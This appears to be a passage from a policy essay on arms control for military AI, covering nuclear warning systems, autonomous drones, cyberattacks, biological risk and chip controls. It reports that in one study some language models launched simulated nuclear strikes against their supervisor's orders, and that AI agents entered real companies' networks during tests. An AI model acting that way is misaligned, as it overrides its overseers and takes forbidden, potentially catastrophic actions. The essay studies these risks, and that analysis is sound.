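Arms control has used this kind of proxy before. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors can count chips, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who recount the missile case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no measurement like the neutron test can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously.

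Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, propose limiting compute only for military AI, which would spare civilian developers. They also suspect that compute is more closely correlated with danger in military systems than in general ones, and they offer this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

The evidence so far mostly goes against limiting military compute. One H100 can train a drone's target detector in a few hours, and the Pentagon's AI agents needed only about six chips during the Iran war. A limit low enough to affect either use would have to cover single servers. The PLA also takes finished models from civilian companies, so a limit on military compute would not cover their training. It could restrain a force that wanted to train its own frontier model or run millions of cyberattacks, but inspectors would need access to the data centers of the agencies least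 likely to admit them.

### Five routes to catastrophe

| Route | Scarce input | Military adoption required | Control that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Reliable warning and time to check it | A lot, but only in one small part of a force | Rules for human decision, crisis communication |
| Autonomous weapons at scale | Motors, batteries, explosives, factories | Substantial | Component controls, rules on use |
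| Cyberattack on vital systems | Knowledge of the target | Little | Limits on access to models, faster repairs |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Laboratory skill and materials | None | Controls on materials, limits on access to models |
| Sudden decisive lead | Frontier compute, then testing and production | Depends on the weapon | Chip controls, verified limits on training |

#### Nuclear warning and command

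In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead, he correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system would allow that kind of disobedience.

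Better software might have recognized the sunlight, but more accurate warning isn't automatically safer. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year. These numbers are invented. When the alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1 percent.

If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, the probability that an alarm is real rises to about 9 percent, so ten out of eleven alarms are still false. Suppose officers believed 5 percent of the old system's alarms but believe 60 percent of the new one's. Leaders would then receive a false warning every 167 years on average, compared with every 200 years under the old system. The new system is slightly more dangerous, even though it produces a tenth as many false alarms, because officers' trust in it grew faster than its accuracy.

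Language models would make poor replacements for Petrov. In an experiment described by Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning didn't prevent this. Those models are now old, and no government is known to be planning to let a model launch nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear command systems to a wider network in which AI sorts incoming information. AI could then shape what a president sees in the few minutes available for a decision, even if only the president can order a launch.

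In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. This was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and officials then planned the first AI dialogue under Trump for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That month, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

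They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. This agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a thousand targets in a morning is still involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

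One side's account of a summit may also be unreliable. After the May meeting, the White House claimed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements didn't affirm, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. On AI, though, Xi took a similar position in public in July, when he urged countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing.

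Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also jointly declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives no date and no commitment to reduce arsenals. Putin said the declaration wouldn't force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' version of the same story (2026). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, had expired in February.

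Outsiders cannot verify a promise to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch. A government could keep the promise anyway, because handing the decision to a machine would put it at risk of an accidental war. The exception is a government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. That fear was the reasoning behind the Soviet "dead hand" system. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense, could fuel a new arms race, and it recommends that the United States and China tell each other which AI-related escalation risks they fear most. That would help because American officials may not know which of their own projects worry Chinese leaders enough to automate launch decisions.

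A promise about the launch decision also does not cover the warning that leads to it. Nuclear states could agree that an alarm must come from two independent systems, one of them without AI, before it reaches a leader.

#### Autonomous weapons at scale

When each drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits how many drones an attacker can fly at once. Autonomy removes that limit, so the number of people an attacker could kill would depend on how many drones its factories can build. The AI needs only a cheap processor, so controls on drone parts could restrain such an attack more than controls on frontier chips.

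If most of Ukraine's 3.3 million drones a year have four motors, it needs about 13 million motors a year. A smuggler supplying them all would have to hide about 300 times as many parts as the largest number of Jetson modules that could have reached Russia in 2023. But at roughly 50 grams per motor, a year's supply would weigh 660 tons and fit on about thirty trucks, so a single border crossing with a friendly country could be enough to defeat the embargo.

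China makes most of these parts, so Washington has little say over who gets them. An embargo on both sides would also hurt a defender such as Ukraine at least as much as the invader. Component controls make more sense against terrorist groups and small states than in a war between major powers.

Rules on use are an alternative. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, and developers must test them realistically. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy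 secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

International talks have produced less. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on a rulebook. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's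 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

Even a treaty would be hard to enforce, because the same drone can fly with a pilot one day and on its own the next. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to examine the wreckage to work out that nobody had been steering the drones.

International law already has a kind of testing requirement. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that have joined it to assess whether using a new weapon would be illegal. But each country judges its own weapons and rarely publishes the result.

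#### Cyberattacks on vital systems

An attacker needs almost no military organization to break into a weakly defended network, so slow military adoption of AI offers little protection against such attacks. Limiting access to the best models helps for a while, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and give defenders access first. But open-weight models catch up in hacking ability after about four to seven months, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

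The value of those months depends on how quickly the defender can install a fix. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in the software that controls a power grid, and an open-weight model could find the same flaw 180 days later. An operator that installs a fix in 45 days has 135 days to spare, but one that can stop its equipment only during yearly maintenance may have none. A government could protect its grid more by paying for spare equipment, which lets operators install fixes without a blackout, than by adding another month to the lead.

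A cyberattack could lead to nuclear war through misunderstanding. Some military networks carry both ordinary and nuclear orders, so an intrusion meant only to disrupt the ordinary ones could look like preparation for a first strike. An AI agent might enter such a network by mistake, as Anthropic's models entered real companies' networks during tests. Fujimoto and Benz cite the AI policy expert Chris Meserole, who argues that such accidents would be very hard to defuse because a government that can't explain why its AI failed can't promise that it won't happen again.

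A hotline is therefore more useful if the people using it can provide evidence, such as complete logs of what the agent did. Logs cost little to keep, and officials give away few secrets if they share only the relevant part. Teng, a Chinese scholar quoted by China Daily (2026), proposes limited cooperation on crisis communication and on AI-enabled threats to hospitals and power grids, as Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risks during the Cold War.

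#### Biological and chemical weapons

A biological attack could kill as many people as a war without any army adopting new technology. A small group would need laboratory skill and materials, and the worry is that AI will supply the skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 novices perform biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

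The result is reassuring but inconclusive, because only about four people out of 77 and five out of 76 succeeded. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Experts may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have the manual skills that a chatbot can't give them. O'Gara and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 finding that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

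Chip controls do little about this route, since one server can answer a small group's questions. Limits on access to closed models help more, but Ball notes that users of open-weight models can strip out the safeguards, often with very little computing. Specialized models need even less computing. Gupta and Reddie cite research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them on no government watchlist. A list of compounds is still far from a weapon because someone has to make them, so controls on dangerous materials and checks by companies that make DNA to order apply whichever model the attacker uses.

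#### A sudden decisive lead

Chip controls are best suited to this route to war, since only a few companies and governments have the compute to build the most capable models. They work by widening the leader's advantage, which protects the leader from a surprise by its rival but also gives the rival more reason to fear one from the leader, and perhaps to strike first.

A mutual limit on the size of training runs would frighten both sides less, and the chip features that O'Gara and colleagues describe could help verify it. It would slow progress without stopping it. With the largest runs frozen at today's size, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of fifteenfold. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take

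ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

The limit would have to cover civilian companies, since they do the frontier training. Fujimoto and Benz's idea of restricting only military AI would not cover that training.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Can a rival check compliance? | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Partly, because chips are physical | Smuggling, rented computing, better algorithms |
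| Limits on model weights and access | Hardly at all | Open-weight models, theft, distillation |
| Drone component controls | Partly, through customs records | Trade in hobby parts |
| Rules for human decision | No | A person who approves whatever the machine proposes |
| Testing requirements | Only if governments share results | Waivers and staff cuts |
| Crisis communication | Yes, by calling | Nobody answers, or nobody can explain what happened |

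Verification matters most where a country would gain by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after signing it. According to Fujimoto and Benz, verification failed because research was spread around the world, both governments and companies did it, and most of it also had peaceful uses. All of this is at least as true of AI software, so a treaty limiting what models can do would probably become a norm without inspectors.

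A country gains much less by breaking a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches or to answer a hotline. These controls require the smallest sacrifice of any in the table and reduce the worst risk, even though nobody can fully verify that people remain in charge of launches. Neither side has to give up its lead, which is why Bessent could say that competition with China wouldn't affect the Shenzhen understanding.

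Washington can impose chip controls alone, which makes them tempting even where another measure would reduce the risk of war more. It can also set testing requirements on its own, but their benefits are less visible, and the Pentagon's testing office lost most of its staff in 2025.

The controls can work against each other. A chip embargo can damage the talks that crisis communication depends on, though Trump and Xi reached an agreement in Shenzhen only days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented computing. Better verification could reduce this conflict. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location checks might keep Washington from extending export controls to more countries.

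### When slow adoption protects

An armed force that takes years to adopt a weapon gives its rivals time to respond. Suppose a force needs 36 months to field a new system and a rival's spies notice after 12. The rival then has two years to build a defense, negotiate or discover that its fears were exaggerated. If AI cuts the process to six months and the spies notice after four, the rival has two months. A software update that makes existing sensors better at finding submarines might give no warning. Slow adoption therefore offers more protection against weapons that have to be built in large numbers than against sudden advances that would threaten a nuclear deterrent.

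Delay also gives a force time to find its own errors. The warship captain who put off an AI update in 2024 may have lost some protection against missiles, but he avoided discovering the update's faults in the middle of a battle. There is a good case for being the last to adopt AI in nuclear command, where speed has little benefit and an error could kill millions.

For defense, however, delay increases risk. A power company is not safer for taking a year to install a fix, and the US Air Force was not safer for taking months to notice the intruders in Cloud One. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) found deep uncertainty about the strategic effects of military AI. They thought its risks and opportunities would depend on how quickly and effectively states adapt, which is hard to reconcile with a general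 preference for delay.

Much of the danger comes from how armed forces speed things up. They can clean data and train people, which also tends to reduce mistakes, or they can skip reviews. The Pentagon's thirty-day target for new models, together with a smaller testing office, encourages them to skip reviews. Officials also reportedly ignored warnings before the Minab school strike, even though no rival was racing to hit the target first.

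Fujimoto and Benz expect commanders in an arms race to conclude that machines should replace slow human operators, and they suggest that each country may be better off insisting that its adversaries keep people in control. Rival countries also have a reason not to cut testing. If both sides cut a year of it, the difference between their adoption lags stays the same, so neither gains a lead in the field, and both have weapons that they understand less well.
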